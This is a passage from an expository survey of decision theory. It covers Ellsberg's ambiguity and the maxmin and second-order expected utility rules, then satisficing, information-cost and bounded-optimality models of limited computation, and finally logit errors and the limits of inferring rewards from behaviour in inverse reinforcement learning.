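So far the agents have had definite probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no probabilities fit. In Baccelli and Mongin's simplified version, an urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. The agent doesn't know how many are black. It first chooses between winning $100 if a drawn ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. It then chooses again, with yellow added as a winning colour to each bet. Ellsberg would bet on red, and then on black or yellow. In both cases he knows the odds of the bet he takes.

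If the agent maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less, the first choice implies that p(red) > p(black). The second implies that

p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow),

and subtracting p(yellow) gives p(black) > p(red). Buchak's formula doesn't help. Since r is increasing, the bet with the higher probability of winning also has the higher value, and the same contradiction follows. David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, of which Buchak's theory is a restricted case, avoids it by assigning weights directly to events. The weights don't have to add up as probabilities do.

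It helps to list the chance of winning each bet for each way of filling the urn.

| Bet | Two black | One black, one yellow | Two yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

### Assuming the worst probability

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that an agent may have a whole set of probabilities, C, and value each option at its lowest expected utility:

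V(f) = the minimum, over every P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

If C includes every way of filling the urn and winning has utility 1, each bet is worth the lowest number in its row. The agent therefore prefers red (worth 1/3) to black (0), and black or yellow (2/3) to red or yellow (1/3), which matches Ellsberg's choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, but they require independence only when the option mixed into both alternatives has a certain outcome. They add uncertainty aversion, which means that an agent that is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0. If a fair coin decides which colour wins, the agent has a 1/3 chance of winning however the urn is filled, so it strictly prefers the coin. Machina's mother also prefers a coin to either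 alternative, but the rule can't represent her because she faces no unknown probabilities.

When the agent knows the odds, an act has the same expected utility under every probability function in C, so the rule reduces to maximising expected utility. It therefore rules out Allais's choices, just as Buchak's rule rules out Ellsberg's.

What else the rule forbids depends on C. Suppose someone makes the opposite choices, betting on black in the first and on red or yellow in the second. If every probability distribution in C gives red its known probability of 1/3, the rule excludes these choices, because the first requires every distribution to put black above 1/3 and the second requires every one to put it below. But if we may choose C freely, we can make the choices fit by supposing that the agent is certain black has a probability of 1/3 and doubtful about red. *A Variation on Ellsberg* argues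 that the generality of such models limits what they can predict.

Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, work out which choices the rule excludes when we know the utilities but not C. They imagine a fund manager who doesn't know which of two long-run effects global warming will have. One investment yields 1 unit of utility in the first case and nothing in the second, another yields the reverse, and a third yields 0.4 in both. No single probability justifies choosing the third, because one of the others must have an expected utility of at least 0.5. The rule does justify it if C is the range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, because all three investments are then worth 0.4.

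But the manager can't value everything as she likes. If she values the first investment at 0.4, she must value three units of it at 1.2. She also can't value the first two investments at more than 1 in total, because together they pay exactly 1. Gilboa and Samuelson's theorem gives a complete test of whether some set C justifies her values. A critic chooses a number for each investment, at most one of them negative, multiplies the investment's payment and the manager's value for it by that number, and adds up the payments and the values separately. If some choice of numbers makes the total value exceed the total payment in every case, no set C justifies her values. Otherwise, some set does. If the manager used a single probability, the critic could use any number of negative multipliers.

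### Averaging over possible urns

An agent may dislike ambiguity without considering only the worst case. In second-order expected utility, the agent also has a probability μ for each way of filling the urn. It finds a bet's expected utility for each way, transforms the result with an increasing function φ, and averages:

V(f) = the sum, over every way P of filling the urn, of μ(P) × φ(expected utility of f under P).

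Suppose μ is 1/4 for two black balls, 1/2 for one of each colour and 1/4 for two yellow, and φ is the square root. A bet on red is then worth about 0.58 and a bet on black 0.49, while red or yellow is worth 0.80 and black or yellow 0.82. The agent makes Ellsberg's choices because the square root lowers the value of bets whose expected utility varies between the possible urns. If φ were a straight line, the agent would maximise expected utility and be indifferent in both choices. If φ were the square, the agent would make the opposite choices.

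Baccelli and Mongin think redescription works better here than for Sen's guest or Allais's agent. They number the balls and define each state by how the urn is filled and which ball the agent draws. We can then treat a bet as giving a chance of winning for each way of filling the urn, as in the table, instead of a sum of money for each colour. The bets on red and black are no longer related to each other in the same way as the second pair of bets, so Ellsberg's choices don't violate the sure-thing principle.

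By itself, this redescription saves the principle as trivially as the others did. But second-order expected utility adds a theory in which the principle holds non-trivially at each of the two levels, and which implies Ellsberg's choices if φ has a suitable shape. Baccelli and Mongin stress that this success depends on redescribing the states and options as well as the outcomes, and that the two-stage formula as a whole is not an expected utility.

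Treating chances of winning as outcomes also works better because we can offer them for certain. The bet on red gives a 1/3 chance of winning however the urn is filled, whereas nobody could offer "nothing, when the average was 139 million" or "500 million, from the gamble" for certain. We can therefore ask the agent to rank chances of winning and use its answers to predict its other bets. However, this means dropping the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's assumption that a lottery over chances counts the same as the one-stage lottery it reduces to.

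The rule still forbids some choices whatever φ is. If one bet offers at least as good a chance as another for every way of filling the urn, the agent can't prefer the second. And an agent that treats the numbered balls as equally likely maximises expected utility whenever it knows what the urn contains, so it still can't make Allais's choices.

### What these agents maximise

Each of these rules gives every option a single number, and the agent chooses the option with the highest number. All these agents therefore have a utility function over their options in the ordinal sense. Except in special cases, none of them maximises expected utility over the original outcomes. Whether to call them utility maximisers depends on whether *u* still measures what it did before.

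A utility function can represent agents who dislike only ambiguity. They maximise expected utility whenever they know the odds, so we can measure their utilities with lotteries whose probabilities they know, as we did with Dora. Such an agent arguably maximises utility but doesn't trust its probabilities.

Saying this of Buchak's agent is more misleading. We took Dora's indifference between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff to show that Bangkok's utility was 0.75. If she weights risk by *r*(*p*) = *p*², the correct figure is (3/4)², or about 0.56, and anyone who assumes she maximises expected utility will mistake some of her caution for a fondness for Bangkok. Her indifference is consistent with either figure, so we need to ask her about other lotteries to find out which is right. According to Buchak's representation theorem, a full set of preferences that satisfies her axioms determines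 *r* uniquely, and determines *u* except for its scale and zero point.

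## Limited computation: treating thinking as a cost or a constraint

The agents considered so far always find the option that ranks highest by their own rule. A bounded agent often doesn't, because its time, memory or computation runs out first. We can still describe it as maximising utility if we count thinking as a cost, or if we compare its behaviour only with other behaviour its limits allow.

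### Taking the first good option

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that there was no evidence that people do expected-utility calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He suggested that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examine the options one at a time, and take the first satisfactory one, which he called satisficing. The aspiration level, which separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

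Satisficing can save a lot of work. Eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions he tried.

Offers for a house usually come one after another, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. In that situation, the best possible rule can be to accept the first offer that meets a threshold, even if that means selling for $16,000 and missing a later offer of $25,000. A seller who took $16,000 when both offers were available would not seem to be maximising anything.

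Suppose Dora is looking for a hotel in Cardiff. Hotels score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and inspecting one costs her effort worth 2 points. If the best hotel so far scores r, the next has a (100 − r)/100 chance of beating it, and if it does, it is better by (100 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from another inspection is therefore

(100 − r)²/200.

At r = 80 this equals 2, so she should keep looking until she finds a hotel that scores at least 80. On average she inspects five hotels, uses 10 points of effort and ends up with a hotel that scores 90. If each inspection took 8 points of effort, her threshold would be 60.

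A satisficer with a threshold of 80 therefore chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would if the outcomes included the effort of searching. But this equivalence assumes that Dora knows how the scores are distributed, and that she can learn nothing about the next hotel from this one. Suppose she is in one of two towns and doesn't know which. In the first, every hotel scores 50. In the second, half score 60 and half score 100. If she sees a 50, she should take it, since the rest are the same. If she sees a 60, she should refuse it, because the next hotel has an even chance of scoring 100. A satisficer can't follow this policy, because any threshold low enough to accept a 50 also accepts a 60.

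A deadline also changes the rule. Simon worked out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house. On any day, it equals the price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offer. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must accept the last. The last offer averages $15,000, so that is the acceptance price on the second day. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect ½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,250, which is the acceptance price on the first. Simon pointed out that calculating these prices requires almost complete information about future offers. He thought most sellers would start high and adjust the price as offers came in.

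### Paying to depart from a default

Dora's cost depends on how many hotels she inspects. A more general approach charges an agent for information, whatever it does to get it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with the probability p₀(x) that an agent would choose option x without thinking. Thinking changes this to p(x), and the agent maximises

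the sum over x of p(x)U(x) − (1/β) × the sum over x of p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and β sets the cost of moving. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm by assuming that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on their probabilities, is higher for less probable results, and adds up over successive steps. Narrowing eight equally likely trips to one therefore costs three times as much as narrowing them to four.

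The best choice probabilities are

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z makes them add up to 1. With equal default probabilities this is the softmax formula, which other researchers read as a description of errors. If Dora's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.75 and 1, each city has a default probability of 1/3, and β is 4, she chooses them with probabilities of about 1%, 27% and 72%. At β = 0 she sticks to her default, and as β grows she chooses Cardiff almost every time.

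This quantity, a (negative) free energy in physics terms, is not an expected utility. Dora's mixture is worth 0.92 in expected utility minus 0.11 for the thinking it takes, or 0.81. Always choosing Cardiff would be worth only 0.73, because it would take more thought. She therefore strictly prefers to randomise, like Machina's mother, which an expected-utility maximiser never does.

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that we can also treat the second term as a limit on capacity, like that of a channel carrying instructions to the agent's muscles or motors. Dora's mixture uses about two thirds of a bit of information. If that were the most she could process, and processing it cost nothing, she would choose the same mixture.

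A cost and a limit have different effects when the stakes change. If we double Dora's utilities and keep the cost of information fixed, she thinks harder and chooses Cardiff 88% of the time. If instead her capacity is fixed, she is already using all of it, so her choice probabilities stay the same.

### Deciding what to notice

In economists' models of rational inattention, an agent decides how much to learn about an unknown state of the world before it acts. Christopher Sims, who introduced the idea, measured learning by the average reduction in the agent's uncertainty, using the same logarithmic units. Other costs are possible, and Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, asked which mistakes could be optimal with no restriction on the cost.

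Ordinary records of choices aren't enough to answer this, because they don't separate what people want from what they perceive (Caplin 2016, *Measuring and Modeling Attention*). The test therefore also uses the true state on each occasion, how likely each state was beforehand, and the utility of each action in each state. Some information cost explains the agent's behaviour if and only if two conditions hold.

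**No improving action switches.** The agent can't do better by always replacing one of its actions with a particular alternative. Suppose it rains on 80% of Dora's trips, and she has to pack boots or sandals. She packs boots on 90% of wet trips and 70% of dry ones, so she does respond to the weather. But wet trips with sandals make up 8% of all her trips, and dry trips with sandals make up only 6%. When she packs sandals, then, rain is more likely than not, and boots would be the better choice. The cost of information can't explain this, because she needs no more information to pack boots every time.

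Under **no improving attention cycles**, the agent can't raise its total utility by swapping what it learns in one decision for what it learns in another. Suppose wet and dry weather are equally likely, and the right shoes are worth 1 on short trips and 10 on long ones. In both kinds of weather, Dora packs the right shoes 90% of the time for short trips and 60% for long ones. Her average utilities are 0.9 and 6, for a total of 6.9. If she swapped how carefully she checks the forecast for the two kinds of trip, they would be 0.6 and 9, for a total of 9.6. Her total information cost would stay the same, so no information cost can make her present behaviour optimal.

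If she had been right 60% of the time for short trips and 90% for long ones, she would have passed. We could then also infer that the better information costs at least 0.3 more, or she would have used it for short trips, and at most 3 more, or she would not have used it for long ones.

In this example, these conditions require only that Dora does no worse than chance and that her accuracy doesn't fall as the stakes rise. Sims's cost function is much more restrictive. If she is right 60% of the time when the right shoes are worth 1, it implies that she is right about 98% of the time when they are worth 10. An accuracy of 90% at the higher stakes would refute Sims's cost function but not the general theory.

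### The best program for a machine

We can also treat limited computation as a constraint and ask which program works best on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would achieve a higher expected utility in its environment. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long is not bounded-optimal.

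One of their examples is an automated mail-sorting facility. Suppose each letter reaches a gate after 2 seconds. One program reads an address in 1 second and is right 80% of the time, a second takes 1.8 seconds and is right 95% of the time, and a third takes 3 seconds and is right 99% of the time. Under the definition, the second program is best, because the third is still reading when the letter reaches the gate. On a machine twice as fast, the third takes 1.5 seconds and becomes the best. The utility function hasn't changed, but an observer who saw only the sorted letters might think the owner had started to care more about accuracy.

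Limits on memory can matter as much as limits on speed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known number of rounds and have unlimited computation, defecting throughout is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that mostly cooperative play can also be an equilibrium if the players are machines with few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds.

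Psychologists apply similar reasoning to people in resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped to develop. Researchers specify a task, the mental operations available and the time or effort each takes, then derive the best strategy and compare it with what people do. For example, people who estimate a quantity after hearing an arbitrary number tend to stay too close to that number. This could be sensible if they start from the number and adjust step by step until another step isn't worth the time. If so, they should adjust further when errors have worse consequences.

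An engineer knows which programs a mail sorter can run, but a psychologist has to infer which operations the mind can perform and how much time or effort each one takes, often from the same kind of behaviour that the theory is meant to explain. Any behaviour is optimal if the list of possible operations is narrow enough; the twitching robot, for example, is bounded-optimal if its machine can run only one program.

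### Deciding how long to decide

Dora had to solve an equation to find her threshold of 80. If thinking takes effort, she should first decide whether the equation is worth solving, and before that whether this decision is worth making, and so on. John Conlisk discussed this regress in his 1996 review of research on bounded rationality. Ortega and Braun describe the difficulty as a paradox, because an agent that must consider its own limits faces a harder problem than an agent without any.

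Barton Lipman replied in 1991 that, under suitable assumptions, we can treat the whole series of decisions about how to decide as one problem and describe the agent as solving it. This makes the theory consistent, but it doesn't explain how a limited agent could find the solution.

Ortega and Braun say instead that the agent must not reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and their formula is an observer's description of the result. Their example is an agent that draws balls numbered 1 to 10 from an urn, where high numbers are rare, and keeps the highest number it draws. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best plan is about 35 draws. But they also say that the agent stops when it feels that further draws aren't worth the effort, which is the kind of judgement they said it must not make.

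Russell and Subramanian's answer is more convincing. They agree that choosing the best computation for each decision is often harder than the decision itself, so they optimise the agent's program instead of each decision. A designer can do this once, on a larger computer, and the agent avoids the regress because it only runs the program. For people, evolution or learning would have to take the designer's place, and we would need evidence that either had found the best program.

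### Invented costs and unobserved calculations

We can make almost any satisficer optimal by choosing the right cost. A threshold of 80 is optimal for Dora if she thinks scores run from 0 to 100 and an inspection costs 2, but also if she thinks they run from 0 to 90 and an inspection costs about 0.56. The free-energy formula is similarly flexible. If adding an option makes its predictions fail, Ortega and Braun allow that the new option may have changed the default probabilities or β. To explain Allais's choices, they also suggest that β might vary with the context.

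Caplin and Dean's conditions show that a theory can be refuted even if its cost is unknown. But the second condition assumes that the same information has the same cost in both decisions. If long trips make Dora so anxious that she can't concentrate on the forecast, her 60% may be the best she can do. Defenders of the theory can answer this objection by measuring the cost separately, such as by timing her, or by estimating it from some decisions and using it to predict others.

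In 2010, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer raised the different objection that behavioural economists add psychological terms to a utility function and fit it to people's choices, but seldom check whether people do any such calculation. These economists present their models as realistic, yet the models, like the theory they replace, describe people only as if they were optimising.

The usual defence of utility maximisation comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, replied that we can watch people make decisions, even second by second, so a theory's claims about the process are predictions too. He added that the theory's successes are often weak evidence for it. People buy less of something when its price rises,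 but Gary Becker had shown that many other rules also produce this pattern. If shoppers with $100 spend a random share of it on coffee, they spend $50 on average, which buys ten bags at $5 each but only five at $10.

Simon had shown that satisficing and optimal search could be formally equivalent. But they may lead to different choices when conditions change. If the cost of inspecting a hotel rises from 2 points to 8, an optimal searcher who knows this immediately lowers the threshold to 60. A satisficer keeps refusing hotels that score 70 until enough disappointments lower the aspiration level. To predict the effect of a new cost, one needs to know which process the agent uses.

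### Agents that predict

In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes the assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback of treating agents as utility maximisers. If the state of the world consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and an agent that updates its beliefs exactly must consider all of them. Levine contrasts this agent with an active predictor, a model from neuroscience that considers only beliefs of some simple form and adopts the one closest to the exact answer. For example, if it treats the 100 facts as independent, it needs to store only 100 probabilities.

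The predictor's goal is also a probability distribution, over the observations it would like to receive. Levine's example is a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C, finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. We can translate any bounded utility function over observations into such a distribution. Dora's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 become probabilities of about 17%, 36% and 47%. The logarithms of these probabilities differ from her utilities only by a constant. If the predictor only minimised its expected surprise relative to this distribution, it would maximise expected utility.

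The predictor also directly values the information it expects from each observation, one step ahead. A utility maximiser values information only if it will help with later choices, and has to plan ahead to find out whether it will. The predictor avoids this effort, but it still has to find a good policy among just as many candidates.

The credit for information can also lead to choices that no expected-utility maximiser would make. Suppose the predictor likes a red room and a blue room equally. If it decides to enter the red one, it learns nothing from seeing red walls, but if it lets a coin decide, it learns from the colour of the walls which room it is in. Under Levine's formula, it therefore strictly prefers to toss the coin.

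## Errors in choice, and inferring what an agent wants

Levine's predictor tosses a coin because its formula ranks tossing highest, but much of the randomness in behaviour comes simply from agents making mistakes. We can keep an ordinary utility function and treat any behaviour that doesn't fit it as error. This makes agents easy to represent, but makes it hard to find out what they want.

### Utility plus noise

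Psychologists first used models of this kind for mistakes in perception. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives the example of people judging which of two lights is brighter. They rarely make mistakes when one light is much brighter, but their answers get closer to random guessing as the difference shrinks. We can explain this by supposing that people perceive each light's brightness with a random error and choose the light that seems brighter.

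The same model works for utilities. If the errors are independent and all come from what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, the agent chooses x with probability

P(x) = e^(λu(x)) / (the sum of e^(λu(y)) over all available options y).

This is the logit formula, and λ is higher when the errors are smaller. If Dora's utilities are 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, she chooses Cardiff 73% of the time when λ is 4 and 99% of the time when λ is 20. The logit formula is the same as the earlier softmax formula, but here Dora chooses Bangkok by mistake rather than to save thought.

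Under logit choice, Dora must choose the better of two cities more often than the worse one, so her majority choices can't form a cycle, although those of Tversky's students did. But the assumption that errors are independent is sometimes unreasonable. Suppose Dora is equally likely to choose Bangkok or Cardiff, and the airline adds a second, identical flight to Cardiff. The formula gives each flight a probability of 1/3, so her chance of going to Cardiff rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The assumption is unreasonable here because if she overrates one flight to Cardiff, she will probably overrate the other too.

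### Errors that fit any behaviour

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended the model to games. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses with error but correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each action. Economists found that this often fits laboratory behaviour much better than Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes mistakes.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good fit may be very weak evidence for the model. For any finite game, and any behaviour in which players sometimes choose every action, some distribution of errors makes that behaviour an equilibrium. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, or must have the same distribution for every action. Of these restrictions, only independence and identical distributions together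 rule out any behaviour.

Goeree and colleagues show how this works for an agent with two options, worth 1 and 2. The agent always values the better option correctly, but it overrates the worse option by 2 on 90% of occasions and underrates it by 18 on the other 10%, so its errors average zero. The worse option therefore seems to be worth 3 on 90% of occasions, and the agent chooses it on all of them.

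We can get the same result with identical distributions if the errors are related. Suppose the error for each option is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10. The worse option's error is always 2 higher than the better option's, unless that would take it above 10, in which case it is 18 lower. The agent again chooses the worse option 90% of the time. A less contrived example of related errors is the professor whose favourite meeting place depends on where she teaches. We could give all three places the same average utility and treat her changes of ranking as error, although she makes no mistakes.

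To get predictions back, we have to restrict the errors. One way is to assume they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the errors of different options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. An agent with exchangeable errors chooses better options more often than worse ones. Goeree and colleagues assume this choice pattern directly instead of deriving it from exchangeability. They also assume that every option has some chance of being chosen, that choice probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, and that raising an option's payoff makes the agent more likely to choose it.

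Their example is a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Ann wins 9 if both show heads and 1 if both show tails, and otherwise loses 1. Bob wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. Heads is better for Ann if Bob shows heads more than a sixth of the time, and tails is better for Bob if Ann shows heads more than half the time. The conditions require Ann to show heads at least half the time and Bob to show heads between a sixth and half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible combinations of the two frequencies meet these requirements. The conditions also imply that Ann will show heads more often if we raise her prize for two heads, whereas in Nash equilibrium she would still show heads half the time. Laboratory experiments with similar games support the prediction that she will show heads more often.

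But sensible agents might violate the requirement that they choose better options more often than worse ones. Suppose three restaurants are worth 1, 2 and 3, and Dora knows the last two well but has heard only vague rumours about the first. If the error in her estimate of the first restaurant's value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, she chooses it about 42% of the time and almost never chooses the second.

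Another restriction is that the distribution of errors stays the same when the options or payoffs change. Under this restriction, removing an option can't make the agent less likely to choose any of the others. Sen's guest violates this condition, because she stops choosing the medium slice of cake when we take away the large one. The restriction may be too strong, since people who would never make a 25-cent error in a decision about pennies could easily make one in a decision about hundreds of dollars. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested a fixed distribution of errors in 2002 and rejected it, as Haile and colleagues report.

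### Recovering rewards from behaviour

Experimenters usually know the payoffs, because they set them. If we don't know the payoffs, Haile and colleagues' theorem implies that we can't infer anything about them from behaviour in a single game unless we restrict the errors further.

Computer scientists face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They often want the rewards rather than just a copy of the behaviour, because a machine could use the rewards to outperform the person it learned from or to act sensibly in new situations.

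Rewards are hard to infer even if the agent never makes mistakes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell point out that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the agent does. They suggest choosing rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes constant rewards, but the agent's actual rewards may not be the ones this method selects.

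We can also change the rewards without changing behaviour, by making changes that cancel out. Suppose Dora travels between cities by train with a discount factor of 0.9. We add 9 to the reward for any action after which she is in Cardiff, and subtract 10 from the reward for any action she takes there. Losing 10 one step later is equivalent to losing 9 now, so she behaves exactly as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem for agents with logit errors. If we know the environment and the discount factor, behaviour determines the rewards except for changes of this kind, in which each state has a number that is discounted and added to the reward for reaching that state, then subtracted in full from the reward for acting there.

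These additions matter if the trains change. Suppose we have recorded the extra 9 as a reward for boarding the noon train, and that train now goes to Swansea. A machine that maximises the rewards we inferred may board it to collect the 9, since it will never incur the charge in Cardiff.

Watching Dora use several timetables would help, because additions that cancel under one timetable generally don't cancel under another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards inferred from sufficiently varied environments will work in new ones, even if those environments don't determine the rewards completely.

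In games, the other players are part of the environment. If Ann always shows heads half the time, an opponent who wants to match her coin and one who wants to avoid matching it have the same expected payoff from heads as from tails. With logit errors, both will show heads half the time, so we can't tell from their choices which one wants to match. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that watching players who keep to fixed policies may reveal only rewards averaged over the other players' actions, and those only up to a constant. Its goal is therefore to learn rewards that roughly preserve how the players respond to each other.

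### Planners and rewards

All these methods assume that we know how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, whether perfectly or with logit errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps each reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

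Suppose Dora misses her train to Cardiff every Friday because she starts packing too late. We would naturally say that she wants to catch the train but underestimates how long packing takes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any policy is also compatible with three degenerate pairs:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** Dora wants nothing, and would follow the same routine whatever she wanted.
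- **A greedy planner with a reward of 1 for each action π prescribes and 0 for any other.** Dora wants to do exactly what she does, and she does it perfectly.
- **An anti-greedy planner with a reward of −1 for each action π prescribes and 0 for any other.** Dora hates everything she does, and she always picks the worst action available.

We can also reverse the natural explanation. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. If (p, R) is compatible with Dora's behaviour, so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. On this reading, Dora wants to miss the train but does what she thinks will help her catch it, and she misses it only because she packs too late.

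A robot built to help Dora would remind her to pack if she wanted to catch the train, and might hide her suitcase if she wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't show which she wanted. Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes it lose at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

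### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But we can build each of the three degenerate pairs by adding a few lines of code to the policy, so they are all close to the minimum length. The pair (−p, −R) is also about as simple as (p, R), since it only adds two minus signs.

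This shows that a preference for simplicity doesn't reliably exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than these. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and account for details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also argue that separating biases from desires requires information beyond the policy, because people disagree about what is rational. In one study of Allais's choices, some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument.

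I find the conjecture less convincing than the proofs. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be that it searches for ways to win, in which case the true pair is one of the simplest. A few extra lines of code could then make the degenerate pairs far less probable. Under the usual way of turning program length into probability, each additional bit halves a pair's probability, so 20 bits make it about a million times less likely. But simplicity wouldn't help us choose between (p, R) and (−p, −R), since a program that looks for the lowest number is no longer than one that looks for the highest.

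### Assuming some competence

People often agree about what someone wants, even when that person makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality and desire that they didn't get from observation alone. If so, we could give machines similar assumptions.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models agents that make only certain kinds of mistake, such as holding false beliefs and giving in to temptation, and infers these mistakes together with the agents' preferences. For example, someone who goes to a closed noodle shop may like noodles and not know the shop is closed. When the researchers asked people to explain such behaviour, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest.

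*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the planner instead. We can't learn the planner and the rewards together without further assumptions, because an agent that maximises R behaves like one that minimises −R. One of the paper's methods starts with an optimal planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Another first learns the planner from tasks with known rewards. For example, we could pay Dora £50 for every train she catches, and if she still missed most of them, we would have evidence that she is bad at packing. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Both methods that use known rewards assume that Dora wants the money and that she makes the same mistakes when nobody is paying her.

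Economists can assume less when the options pay money. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) let an agent make almost any kind of error, as long as it is always more likely, by at least some fixed margin, to choose the option it prefers. They also assume that it prefers more money to less. Under suitable conditions, we can then estimate its utility function as accurately as we like by observing enough choices. The two assumptions exclude the anti-maximiser, which usually chooses what it likes less.

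If we assume the wrong kind of competence, our method will still produce an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that we can recover a well-defined reward under the logit assumption by solving linear equations, but notes that this need not be the agent's reward if the agent chooses differently. For example, if we used a logit model to explain Dora's regular lateness, we would infer that she doesn't much want to catch the train.

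### Other beliefs behind the same preferences

Even if an agent makes no mistakes and satisfies every axiom, its preferences don't settle what it believes or wants. We saw that Dora's preferences fit a formula that multiplies transformed utilities instead of adding. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that we can change her beliefs in a similar way. Replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that an impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. Then rank options by the sum of

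(b − 1) × u

over their outcomes. This is always nine times the expected utility, so the ranking stays the same. But Dora's degrees of belief no longer behave like probabilities. If rain has a probability of 0.3, she believes in rain to degree 3.7 and in dry weather to degree 7.3. These add up to 11, although she believes that one or the other will happen to degree 10.

If this only changes the scale on which we measure belief, then the rule that degrees of belief must add up like probabilities is also partly a matter of scale, and we can't use Dora's preferences to show that her beliefs obey it.

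Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that an agent's real beliefs and desires may not match its preferences at all. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximiser, receives a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler, yet still prefers the actions that keep her safe. Savage's theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, which no longer represent what he believes and desires.

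Nobody could be in this state if beliefs and desires necessarily guided preferences, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that this is an extra assumption, which the theorem doesn't supply. They also doubt that it is true of people. Beliefs and desires affect emotions as well as choices, and emotions can interfere with choices. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk.

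This suggests looking for evidence other than choices. If Holmes felt disappointed whenever Adler escaped, we would have reason to doubt the utilities the theorem gives him. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, agrees that we shouldn't mistake utilities for desires, but concludes that we should treat them only as a summary of choices. People have simple desires, such as to drink some coffee, whereas the preferences in decision theory are over very detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee on a morning when one isn't late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. It is implausible that people have a separate desire for each of these outcomes. Thoma thinks we can infer the simpler desires from the pattern of detailed preferences.

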